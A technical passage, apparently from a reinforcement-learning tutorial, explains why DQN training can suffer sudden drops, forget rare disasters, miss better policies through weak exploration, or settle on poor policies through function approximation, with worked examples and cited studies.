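| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
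| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah was the only task where the critic's predictions followed the variation in returns fairly well, so ordinary PPO may have had less to gain there. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only four tasks.

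The measured size of a safe neighbourhood also depends on how it is defined. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far a successful policy's weights can be perturbed before the perturbed copies can no longer do the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which search by random variation and selection, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much perturbation as PPO policies, depending on the threshold.

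These percentages should not be applied to a DQN. Rahn and colleagues report similar effects on Atari games, and policy churn gives a reason to expect them, but their size may be quite different. An engineer with a simulator can repeat the test on a DQN by making many single updates from the same checkpoint and testing each resulting policy. The result matters most if the agent will keep learning in use. A fixed policy receives no updates, so its left-tail probability is not its failure rate. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy with a smaller tail may also handle disturbances better after deployment.

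### Early warnings of diverging values

Sometimes the estimated values keep growing until training breaks down. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of this in SAC on continuous-control tasks. They deliberately used very wide critics without normalization and made several updates per step, settings that often cause divergence. They automatically stopped a run when the critic's loss or the average size of its values, |Q|, exceeded a fixed limit.

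With four updates per step on Walker2d, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps. Runs whose |Q| grew faster between steps 5,000 and 15,000 tended to stop earlier. For pairs of runs, predicting that the one with faster growth would stop first was right 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on a second task, Ant, compared with 50% for guessing. At step 15,000, |Q| in the runs that later stopped was typically less than a hundredth of its level at the stop.

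The share of inactive units in the critic, which researchers often monitor as a sign of trouble, was not a useful warning. On HalfCheetah, critics with more than three quarters of their units inactive kept learning. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced the number of Walker2d runs that stopped learning from 17 of 32 to 0 of 32, but it also lowered the median return.

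The exact thresholds do not carry over to DQNs, and Bu and colleagues had to calibrate theirs separately for each configuration. A DQN's value estimates can instead be checked against a simple upper limit. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, no true action value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an estimate of 150 must be wrong. Growing estimates below that limit are also worth investigating, but a single update can damage the policy even when all the values look reasonable.

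### Forgetting rare disasters

A policy that has learned to avoid a disaster stops producing examples of it. Suppose a replay buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions, ten of which show the disaster. A random minibatch of 32 contains on average 32 × 10/1,000,000 = 0.00032 of them, so one appears about once every 3,125 minibatches. Between appearances, the network trains on thousands of minibatches of other data, and any of those updates can change its estimates near the disaster.

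If the agent makes one update every four steps, as Double DQN does, a transition stays in a buffer of this size for 250,000 updates. The ten disaster transitions are then sampled about 80 times in total before new data overwrites them. After that, the buffer holds no such transitions unless the agent has another disaster.

Random exploration can keep adding such examples to the buffer. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and 4.9% of them contain a fatal random action, as in the earlier example with an ε floor of 0.01. The buffer then holds about 49 disaster transitions, and one appears in roughly every 640 minibatches. Setting ε to zero late in training prevents these accidents, but it also means that exploration no longer adds disaster transitions to the buffer.

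Prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large prediction errors more often, only partly solves the problem. It uses each transition's error from the last time the network trained on it. If the network had learned the disaster well by then, the recorded error is small and stays small while the network forgets.

The resulting drop can look sudden even though the forgetting was gradual. Suppose the safe action has an estimated value of 95, while the estimate for the fatal action drifts from −500 to −100, then to 50 and 90. The greedy policy still chooses the safe action, so a test at ε = 0 shows no change. When the fatal action's estimate passes 95, the policy starts choosing that action instead.

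In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) described how further training can damage a DQN's policy. In their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill can move left (downhill) or right (uphill). Reward increases with height, but going too far uphill leads to a fatal fall. A DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training its policy collapsed to always moving right. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, DQNs eventually failed at a constant rate.

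Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It keeps the states that preceded catastrophes in a separate danger buffer, so ordinary data never overwrites them, and takes half of each training batch from there. The Q-learning target for a move then becomes

r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′),

where F is the predicted danger and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The formula omits the discount γ, as the paper does in this case.) On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes.

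The Atari results gave less clear evidence about forgetting. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe. On Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the reward, but the agent lost lives about as often as it did without it. On Asteroids, intrinsic fear improved both measures. The largest gain was on Freeway, where the ordinary DQN never earned any reward within the time limit, so it had no good policy to forget.

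Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than an ordinary DQN, which suggests that the rarity of these states in the replay buffer is only part of the problem. In Adventure Seeker, reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network can easily predict high values beyond it too. A penalty that begins several steps before the fall corrects the values where the agent can still turn back.

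The penalty can also make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a perfect danger predictor, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λp in average reward, where p is the probability that the original optimal policy is in a danger state. With λ = 40, their setting for Adventure Seeker, a p of 1% allows a loss of up to 0.4.

Later work has looked more broadly at how networks lose the ability to learn. Chen and colleagues review studies in which networks overfit their early data or developed many inactive units, along with remedies such as periodic resets. These remedies can help a network learn again after a disaster, but they don't put missing examples back in the buffer. Even engineers who don't use intrinsic fear can still use a separate store of dangerous states for testing.

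### Finding the cause of a drop

An engineer can usually separate these causes if the training program has saved enough information. It should save checkpoints regularly and record each episode's starting state, its actions and which of them were random. The following steps then apply:

1. Keep the last checkpoint before the drop and the first one after it, along with the worst episode from the drop.
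2. Look for random actions shortly before the episode went wrong. Finding one is not enough, because with ε at 0.05 an ordinary 200-step episode contains about ten.
3. Restore the simulator to just before the suspicious action, load the network from that moment and continue with greedy actions. If the environment is random, repeat this many times. If no random action looks suspicious, replay the whole episode greedily from its start.
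4. Run the previous section's test, at ε = 0 and at the training floor, on both checkpoints from the same starts.

If the greedy replay succeeds, the random action probably caused that particular failure. If it fails, the policy itself cannot handle the situation. (The network may have changed several times during the original episode, so a replay with a single checkpoint will not always reproduce it exactly.) The test of both checkpoints shows whether the policy has also become worse overall:

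| Later checkpoint at ε = 0 | Later checkpoint at the floor | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As good as before | As good as before | Bad luck, or a rare weakness that the test missed |
| As good as before | Worse | The greedy route now leaves less room for random mistakes |
| Worse | Worse | Training has damaged the greedy policy |
| Worse | As good as before | The greedy policy gets stuck and random moves free it |

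The second row could describe an agent that has switched to the edge route in the cliff-walking example. The results in the last two rows rule out the later checkpoint for greedy deployment, but the earlier one may still be usable if it passes its own tests.

The first row is the hardest to interpret. If a dangerous situation arises in one episode in 1,000, a test of 100 episodes has only about a 10% chance of including it. The engineer should therefore keep a fixed set of states from just before known disasters and run every checkpoint from them. Plotting the estimated values of the safe and fatal actions in these states also helps to distinguish forgetting from a single bad update. If the fatal action's value rises gradually over many checkpoints, that suggests forgetting, while a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints suggests a bad update.

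Deleting the dip from the plot as an outlier can hide a real fault. In the fatal-action example with a floor of 0.01, deleting every fatal episode would raise the reported average from 71 to 100. That is the right figure for the greedy policy, but only because random actions caused all the failures. If the greedy policy had caused some of them, the deletion would have removed the evidence.

Smoothing keeps the bad episodes in the average but makes them hard to see. The best-scoring checkpoint is not necessarily a reliable replacement for the final network, since its high score may be partly luck. A smoothed curve is fine for showing the general trend, as long as the plot also shows the individual returns and marks the episodes where a greedy replay failed.

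## How too little exploration leaves a second-best policy in place

An engineer can tell that something went wrong when the return drops suddenly, but there is no such sign when a run never finds the best policy, because the return rises, levels off and stays there.

Suppose the cart on the five-position track learns to move left from every position because most of its early episodes ended at the nearby reward of 1. Nearly every episode then consists of one move to the left, and the replay buffer fills with copies of that transition. At ε = 0.1, the cart reaches the reward of 5 in only about one episode in 7,240. The network's values for the right-hand side stay wrong because almost no data arrives to correct them, so the cart keeps moving left. This policy is locally optimal, meaning that training does not leave it even though a better one exists. A run of 100,000 episodes would still reach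 the larger reward about 14 times, so this cart may well recover, but on a longer track it might never do so.

### A reward ten steps away

Suppose a large reward lies ten steps from the start. At each step, one of two actions leads towards it and the other ends the episode with a small reward. The agent has already found the small reward, and its greedy policy always collects it. At ε = 0.1 the agent takes the other action with probability 0.05, so an attempt reaches the large reward with probability

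0.05^10 ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about one in ten trillion. A simulator that runs 1,000 attempts per second would need more than 300 years on average. In general, as Dabney and colleagues note, any particular sequence of k exploratory actions has probability (ε/|A|)^k. The table shows the average number of attempts for two actions, so |A| = 2:

| Steps to the reward | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
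|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8,000 | 8 million |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 3.2 million | 320 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 million | 10 trillion | 10^23 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10^26 | 10^46 |

At ε = 0.1, each extra step multiplies the wait by 20. Halving ε multiplies the wait for a ten-step chain by 1,024.

If ε never falls below a fixed floor, the probability that the agent has found the reward approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. This is little help in practice, because after a billion attempts at ε = 0.1, the probability is still only about 1 in 10,000.

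The agent is most likely to complete the chain early in training, while ε is close to 1. If ε falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over 10,000 episodes and the greedy action is always wrong at every step, the agent completes the ten-step chain about once on average, and 37% of runs never complete it. With twenty steps, only about one run in 2,000 succeeds. Even on the ten-step chain, a single success may not be enough for the agent to learn the better policy, since it adds just ten transitions to the replay buffer.

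Random moves work much better when there are rewards along the way. If every second step of the ten-step chain offered a slightly larger reward than the one before, the agent would need only two non-greedy moves at a time. It could reach the end in about 2,500 attempts, provided it learned from each success immediately. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) formalizes this idea as the "myopic exploration gap", which compares another policy's advantage over the current one with how well random deviations from the current policy can reveal that advantage.

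Without such intermediate rewards, the problem resembles a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that ε-greedy exploration learns reasonably well in one-step decisions, but on a lock its losses grow exponentially with the number of steps, which makes it "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal". *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a lock on which Q-learning that starts with all its values at zero changes none of them until the agent enters the whole correct sequence.

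### Deep Sea and Montezuma's Revenge

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of lock into a standard test called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. An agent that always goes right receives a reward of 1 at the end, for a total of 0.99 after penalties. The action that means "right" differs from square to square but stays the same across episodes. The small penalties teach the agent to go left, which leads to a flat learning curve at 0.

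The tests covered grid sizes from 10 to 50, with 10,000 episodes at each size. DQN and A2C, an actor-critic method, scaled badly, and only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on larger grids. It trains several value estimates on different samples of the data and follows one of them for a whole episode, so its exploratory moves form a consistent plan.

The best-known hard-exploration test is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross rooms full of traps and collect keys. DeepMind's 2015 DQN scored nothing on it, as Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, recounts. Ten years of improvements to DQN did not necessarily help. BTR, the DQN descendant of Clark and colleagues, matches or beats humans on 52 of 60 Atari games, but not on these three:

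| Game | Human | DQN | Rainbow | BTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 1,113 | 21,353 | 100 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 13 | 1,537 | 1 |

The older Rainbow agent beats BTR on all three, so a much stronger learner can still explore worse. Clark and colleagues attribute BTR's trouble on such games to its lack of an explicit exploration component.

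### Longer random moves and directed search

Dabney and colleagues proposed εz-greedy, a small change to ε-greedy exploration. When the agent explores, it picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where the probability of n is proportional to 1/n². About 6.4% of these repeats last ten steps or more. If the same action is correct at every step of the ten-step chain, an attempt at ε = 0.1 succeeds with probability at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.064, or about 1 in 310, compared with 1 in 10 trillion under ε-greedy.

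εz-greedy's advantage depends on actions having consistent effects. It clearly helped on a version of Deep Sea where each action always has the same effect. When Dabney and colleagues varied the effect of each action from square to square, as the standard test does, it did no better than ordinary ε-greedy. Repeating an action many times can also waste time against a wall or carry the agent into a hazard.

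On 57 Atari games, εz-greedy raised the R2D2 agent's median score from 16.4 to 17.8 times human level. It also reduced the average shortfall on games where the agent scored below humans. RND, which rewards the agent for reaching screens that a second network predicts badly, lowered the median to 11.1 and increased the shortfall. Such curiosity bonuses often did better on the hardest games but harmed performance on many others.

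Several recent methods explore more deliberately. One, from Vashishtha's *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), mixes real transitions with invented ones that carry random positive rewards. It trains the network on this mixture before each episode, then plays greedily for the whole episode. The invented rewards raise the estimated value of unvisited squares, which leads the agent to try them. On Deep Sea with N = 20, the method learned the best policy in all ten seeds after about 600 episodes, versus about 5,200 for an improved Bootstrapped DQN. It solved N = 50 in about 1,925 episodes. Without the invented transitions, it never found the goal. The method needs a list of all valid squares and the size of the largest reward, which an engineer may not have for a real task.

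The best results on the hard Atari games without game-specific knowledge come from Mhammedi and Cohan's *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026). Their program, GowU, runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, GowU replaces it with a duplicate of the copy that has the highest reward or, in a tie, the most unfamiliar state. Policy training begins only after this search, when a PPO agent practises from points near the end of the best trajectories. Its starting point then gradually moves back towards the beginning.

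| Game | GowU | Go-Explore | BYOL-Hindsight | MEME | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 196,312 | 43,791 | about 14,500 | 9,429 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall! | 101,972 | 6,945 | about 16,200 | 7,821 | −3 |
| Venture | 6,436 | 2,281 | about 2,300 | 2,583 | 1,859 |

Go-Explore also searches by returning to saved states. Its scores here are for the version without game-specific knowledge. The last three methods reward novelty. GowU's worst training run on Montezuma's Revenge still scored 130,501. It also learned four simulated robot tasks from images, with success rates between 95% and 100%. But GowU needs a simulator that can restore any earlier state, which is rarely possible with physical equipment.

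Even with directed methods, progress on one test may not carry over to another. Carlson extended Go-Explore with a bonus for states that surround an unvisited region. The extended version found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore, but its score on Montezuma's Revenge was no different because such regions are rare in that game. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most methods that use curiosity rewards fail to score at all in Montezuma's Revenge.

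### Losing a reward after finding it

An agent can also find a good reward and then lose access to it. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions against a rival who always bids 5. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, so the agent's best bid is just above 5. An agent that loses every auction gets a return of exactly 0.

The agents started with bids around 10 and could increase their profit by bidding less. Some then bid below 5, which was too low to win. The agents used policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions according to the returns that follow. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, a batch of zero returns produces an update of zero, so the agent doesn't learn to raise its bids. If bids have slipped to an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 1 in 32,000 wins. With 250 bids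 per round of training, the agent would see a winning bid about once every 126 rounds, and the basic experiments lasted only 500 rounds.

Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every setting tested, but actor-critic agents still sometimes collapsed. Near one collapse, the critic valued bids just above 5 at about −5 and lower bids at about 0, when the true values were roughly 15 and 10. The critic had ranked the lower bids above the better ones, and smaller updates cannot correct that mistake. These results come from three seeds per setting in one simulated auction.

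Zero collapse was found in policy-gradient methods. A DQN would probably recover in the same auction, because it would choose from a fixed list of bids and keep trying some at random. If half the listed bids were above 5, a minimum exploration rate of 0.05 would produce random winning bids on about 2.5% of steps. The same rate would help much less if regaining the lost reward took ten correct moves in a row.

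### Checking for a missed better policy

Comparing the DQN's plateau with the returns of simple rules takes little effort. If a random policy, a constant action or the existing controller beats the plateau, a better policy exists, as happened with constant power in the wireless task. But a trapped agent can pass this check. On Deep Sea, random play earns about −0.005 on average because half its moves incur the small penalty, so a DQN stuck at 0 scores slightly better than random play.

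An upper bound on the return shows how much improvement could remain after learning plateaus. No policy on Deep Sea can earn more than 1, so a return of 0 leaves room for a large improvement, while 0.98 would leave almost none. A gap between the return and the bound does not prove that a better policy exists, since it may be that no policy can achieve the bound.

For a small version of the task, the engineer can often calculate the best policy exactly by working backwards from the final step. Deep Sea with N = 10, for example, has only 55 reachable squares. The engineer can then train the DQN on gradually larger versions, using the exploration schedule planned for the real task, to find the size at which it starts to miss the best policy. Success on the small version alone is weak evidence that the schedule will work on the real task, because random play needs about 1,000 episodes to find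 the reward at N = 10 and about a million at N = 20.

If the engineer suspects where a better outcome is, they can start training near it. On the ten-step chain, an agent that starts one step from the large reward needs only one non-greedy move. If the starting point moves back one step after each success, and the agent learns from each success immediately, it needs about 250 attempts in total at ε = 0.1. The engineer then tests the policy from the normal start. If it beats the old plateau, the original run lacked the right data. If the agent still learns a poor policy with plenty of good data, the cause may be [how the network represents values](#).

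The engineer can also repeat training with a higher minimum ε, a slower decline in ε, εz-greedy or a directed exploration method, and then compare the final policies with exploration switched off. A single better result proves that the first run missed something. BTR, for example, improved on Double Dunk with ε-greedy moves. If nothing improves, how much that shows depends on how far the new runs could realistically search. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 makes a five-step chain easy to complete, but a twenty-step chain would still take about a trillion attempts.

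### Why agreement between seeds is weak evidence

When Vashishtha trained a standard DQN on Deep Sea with N = 20, none of the ten runs reached the goal in 10,000 episodes each. Ten agents that chose actions at random for the same number of episodes would have a 91% chance of all missing the goal too, so ten curves that level off at the same return are weak evidence that no better policy exists.

A new seed changes which random moves the agent makes, but barely changes how far those moves can take it. Suppose each run has a 1-in-2,000 chance of finding a better policy if there is one, as in the twenty-step example. Ten runs would then all miss it 99.5% of the time. They would also agree if no better policy existed, so their agreement is only weak evidence that there isn't one. One run with a different exploration method can be more informative than ten more seeds.

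### When a second-best policy is good enough

A policy that collects less reward than it could is suboptimal, but it is unsafe only if it causes harm that its specification rules out. Suppose a warehouse robot must deliver each package within 90 seconds and never enter an aisle where people work. A policy that takes 60 seconds and stays out of that aisle meets the specification, even if an undiscovered route takes 45 seconds. The shorter route might also leave less room for error, like the path along the cliff edge.

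More search can also find rewards the designer never intended. Mhammedi and Cohan had to add a rule to stop their search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in Montezuma's Revenge. If the reward leaves out something important, a policy may score higher while doing the intended task less well.

Further search also stops being worthwhile at some point. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) proposes trying an unfamiliar action only if the expected improvement is large enough. Suppose an untried action is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the best known action has value v. The expected improvement is then (1 − v)²/2. If the agent requires an improvement of at least 0.01, it stops trying new actions once v exceeds about 0.86. This rule depends on the assumed range, so if an engineer wrongly assumes that no reward exceeds 1, the agent could stop before finding a reward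 of 5.

An engineer who accepts a second-best policy still needs evidence that it is safe, and limited exploration makes that evidence harder to get from training. In an open grid, Dabney and colleagues found that an ε-greedy agent rarely left a narrow band around its greedy route, even at ε = 0.5. If a collision or a faulty sensor takes the warehouse robot far from its usual route, its network has to select actions in situations that were rare in its training. The engineer should therefore also test the policy from positions the robot would not normally reach.

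## How function approximation can make a poor policy a stable end point

An agent that almost never reaches a better reward lacks the data to learn about it. But a DQN can also settle on a poor policy while it keeps trying every action in every state, even if its network could represent the true values exactly. In that case, the cause is how the network fits its values to the data, and more exploration may not help.

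### One update, many values

A network uses the same weights for every state. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and gives state X the value w and state Y the value 2w. An update that raises X's value from 1 to 2 also raises Y's from 2 to 4, whatever the agent has experienced in Y.

If the true values are 3 for X and 2 for Y, no single weight fits both, so the fit depends on how often each state appears in the data. With 95% of the data from X, the least-squares fit gives X a value of 2.65, which is fairly close, and Y a value of 5.30, which is far too high. With 95% of the data from Y, the fit gives Y a value of 2.05, which is close, and X a value of 1.03, which is far too low.

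In a DQN, the network's values determine the greedy action, and the ε-greedy policy determines the proportion of each state in the replay buffer. The network then learns its next values from that buffer. The fit is therefore worst in states the agent rarely visits, but the agent relies on the values of those states when it compares its usual action with an alternative.

More accurate value estimates don't guarantee a better policy, as *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) points out. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 9. An agent that estimates them at 14 and 5 is far off but still picks the better action. If its estimates improve to 9.4 and 9.6, it picks the worse one.

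### A choice between two paths

In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) built three small tasks in which this loop goes wrong even without randomness. In one task, the agent goes from the start either left through states B and D or right through states C and E. The total reward is 0 for going left and 2 for going right. The approximator uses one number for both B and E and another for both C and D.

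The algorithm repeats two steps. It fits the two numbers to the true values of the states on its current path, then switches to whichever of B and C looks better. B is truly worth 0 and C is truly worth 2 in all three tasks, which differ only in D and E:

| True value of D | True value of E | B and C after going left | B and C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Alternates forever |
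| −1 | −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps its first choice |
| −1 | 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

In the first task, an agent that goes left learns that D is worth 1. C shares D's number, so C looks better than B and the agent switches to the right. There it learns that E is worth 3, which makes B look better than C, and it switches back. In the third task, the same kind of sharing makes the left path look better whichever way the agent went last.

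Exploration does not help in the third task. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, the fitted values are 3ρ for B and 3ρ − 1 for C, so left looks better by exactly 1 for every ρ. Exploration can help in the second task, but an agent whose greedy action is left switches to right only if ρ is above 1/4, which requires ε above 0.5.

Once the agent in the third task always goes left, its predictions are exactly right in every state it visits, so a low training error would not reveal the problem. Young and Sutton found the same kinds of behaviour when they replaced true returns with estimated targets and when they used neural networks.

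### The pull of each policy

Researchers had known about such oscillations since the 1990s. De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that a related method, approximate value iteration, can oscillate forever and may have no stable solution at all. In the same year Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that the weights of SARSA with a linear approximator can oscillate but cannot grow without limit. Each policy pulls the weights towards its own fixed point. There are finitely many policies, so one large sphere contains all these points, and any update from far enough outside it moves the weights inwards on average. Gordon warned that the bound was too loose to show that the learned values were useful. (Q-learning lacks even this guarantee and can diverge.)

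Gopalan and Thoppe worked out where the weights can end up. They studied a linear version of DQN, in which

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ.

Here φ(s,a) is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes the state s and action a, and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts. The analysis has four steps.

1. Divide the space of weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Doubling all the weights doubles every value and changes no ranking, so each region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Two states with two actions each allow at most four regions. Ten states with ten actions allow up to ten billion.
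2. Find the average update in each region. The greedy policy is constant there, so the ε-greedy policy visits each state and action with fixed frequencies. For the region of policy a, the average update has the direction b_a − A_a θ. The vector b_a is Φᵀ D_a r and the matrix A_a is Φᵀ D_a (I − γP_a) Φ, where Φ contains the features of all state-action pairs, D_a their visit frequencies, r their average rewards, and P_a the probabilities of the next state and its greedy action.
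3. Find the point where that update is zero, θ = A_a⁻¹ b_a, which the paper calls the region's landmark. Normally the updates pull the weights towards it. If the landmark lies inside the region, training can stop there. If it lies outside, the weights cross a border on their way to it, the greedy policy changes, and a different pull takes over.
4. Check the borders. If the updates on both sides point towards the border, the weights cannot leave it. They slide along it until the two pulls cancel, while the greedy policy keeps switching.

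The last case can occur with a single weight, θ. Suppose the update is −1 when θ is positive and +1 otherwise, and the step size shrinks over time. θ then jumps back and forth across 0 in ever smaller steps and converges to 0, even though the update is never zero. An ordinary differential equation cannot describe this, so Gopalan and Thoppe used a differential inclusion, which allows any mixture of the neighbouring updates at a border.

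The weights can therefore converge while the greedy policy keeps changing. They approach a point on the border between policies, but tiny movements keep taking them across it, and each crossing changes the greedy action in at least one state. This oscillation between particular policies is permanent, unlike the short-term policy churn that also occurs in healthy runs.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2026), in *Does DQN Learn?*, extended the analysis to include a replay buffer and a target network. For their main theorem, they assume that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the agent can keep reaching every state under each policy. With probability 1, the weights then either grow without limit or converge to a set where the differential inclusion allows them to stay forever, such as a landmark or a balance point on a border. Which sets are possible depends on the exploration rate, the discount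 factor and the features, because these appear in A_a and b_a. The length of the replay buffer, the refresh rate of the target network and the step sizes can affect which of these sets a particular run reaches, but not which sets are possible.

### Three runs from one start

The paper's main example is the two-state task mentioned earlier, in which three runs started from the same weights. One run ended at the best policy, one ended at a worse policy, and one oscillated between two others. Each state has two actions. Action 2 in state 1 gives an average reward of 0.785, and the other three choices all give negative rewards. The best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, because action 1 leads from state 2 back to state 1 with probability 0.79, while action 2 does so with probability 0.43.

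With γ = 0.9, one of the two features equals the true optimal action values, so the weights (1, 0) represent them exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe set ε to 0.05 and started all three runs from weights at which the greedy policy was already optimal.

The published rewards, probabilities and features are enough to calculate why the runs ended so differently. The table gives the true value of each greedy policy from the two states, and the landmark towards which its data pull the weights:

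| Action in state 1, state 2 | Value from state 1, state 2 | Landmark | Region that contains the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (optimal) | 2.58, 1.91 | (1.00, 0.00) | Its own |
| 2, 2 | 0.39, −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | Its own |
| 1, 1 | −1.34, −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | That of policy 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | −2.38, −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | That of policy 1, 1 |

The first two policies are stable end points because their landmarks lie in their own regions. Under each of the other two, updates move the weights into the other's region, so a run that gets caught between them alternates forever. The two policies' updates cancel out near (−1.07, 0.20), where about 89% of them come from policy 1, 2, the worst of the four. The reward curve of such a run could still look flat, because a moving average would blend the two policies' returns.

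Chance early in training probably decides which end point a run reaches. The step size at update n was 2/n, so the first few updates were very large, and the replay buffer held only ten transitions, so a few unrepresentative samples could move the weights out of the optimal region. Once the steps had become small, the weights would move in whichever direction the updates in their current region pushed them.

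Sutton listed the behaviour of linear SARSA as an open problem in 1999. He described its weights as chattering near a good policy and asked what could be guaranteed about that policy's quality. In this example, a linear DQN can chatter between the two worst policies.

### When every run ends at the worst policy

Runs that end in different places at least warn the engineer that something is wrong. In a second two-state example from Gopalan and Thoppe, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, every run converges to the same policy, and it is the worst of the four. The same calculation gives:

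| Action in state 1, state 2 | Value from state 1, state 2 | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (optimal) | −0.34, 0.72 | (−0.56, 0.10) |
| 1, 2 | −0.56, 0.38 | (−0.85, 0.17) |
| 2, 2 | −4.16, −1.28 | (−3.19, −1.72) |
| 2, 1 (worst) | −4.36, −1.86 | (−2.05, −2.75) |

All four landmarks lie in the region of the worst policy. Even an agent that starts with the optimal policy collects data that move its weights into that region, where they stay. The features cannot represent the true values exactly in this task, but they can represent the optimal policy. For example, the greedy policy is optimal when the weights are (−1, −10).

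Ten seeds would produce ten runs that agree on the policy and its return. That agreement would show that the procedure is repeatable, but not whether the policy is good. Comparing the policy with random play would reveal the failure, since choosing actions at random has a value of −1.98 from state 1 and −0.31 from state 2.

These two tasks illustrate the theory but do not show how common such failures are. Gopalan and Thoppe nevertheless conclude that practitioners must expect unreliable behaviour unless their task is structured so that the possible end points belong to good policies.

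### Why this is not an ordinary local minimum

People often describe a network stuck with a poor solution as being in a local minimum. In supervised learning, a network learns from fixed examples with correct answers, and training reduces a fixed measure of error called the loss. A local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights reduces the loss.

A DQN's loss changes during training because its targets depend on its own estimates and its data depend on its policy. Each update reduces the error on the current data, but the next policy may produce different data on which the error is larger. These updates are not guaranteed to improve the return.

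The end points also need not be better than neighbouring policies. In the first example, the region of the stable but inferior policy 2, 2 borders the optimal region. A method that compared the returns of neighbouring policies would cross that border, but the linear DQN stays at policy 2, 2 because the data from that policy pull its weights towards a landmark on the same side.

With a table, the pulls still change abruptly at the borders, but they can't create a trap. Each entry moves towards its own target without changing the others. How often the agent tries an action affects how fast its entry moves, but not the target. Gopalan and Thoppe show that the largest error in the table shrinks in every region, at least as fast as e^(−p(1−γ)t), where p is the lowest frequency of any state-action pair under any of the ε-greedy policies and t measures training time. Less exploration lowers p and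 slows learning, but every region still leads to the optimal values. When states share weights, the visit frequencies also determine which values the weights move towards.

### Smoother policies

Part of the trouble is that the greedy choice changes abruptly. When two actions have almost equal values, a tiny change in the weights can switch an action's probability from 2.5% to 97.5%. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) reviews results for policies whose action probabilities change gradually with the values. If the probabilities change gradually enough, linear SARSA converges to a single point.

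That result requires a policy that responds only weakly to what the agent has learned. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) proves a weaker result for policies that respond more strongly. If the rewards are not too large, a version of SARSA that keeps its weights within a fixed boundary converges at a known rate to a smaller region inside that boundary, though the weights may still oscillate within that region. Neither result covers a DQN, which uses the maximum action value in its target and normally acts ε-greedily.

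### A proof that DQN can converge

There is also a positive result for deep networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, proved that a DQN with ε-greedy exploration approaches the optimal values, up to a limited error, under these conditions:

- Some setting of the network's weights, W*, represents the optimal values exactly.
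- The transitions in each minibatch are independent samples from the states and actions that the current ε-greedy policy visits in the long run. (An appendix extends the result to dependent samples.)
- Training starts close enough to W*. The permitted distance shrinks as the layers get wider.
- The replay buffer is large enough. The required size grows with the cube of the layer width, so doubling the width requires about eight times as many transitions.
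- ε falls according to a schedule tied to the remaining distance from W*.

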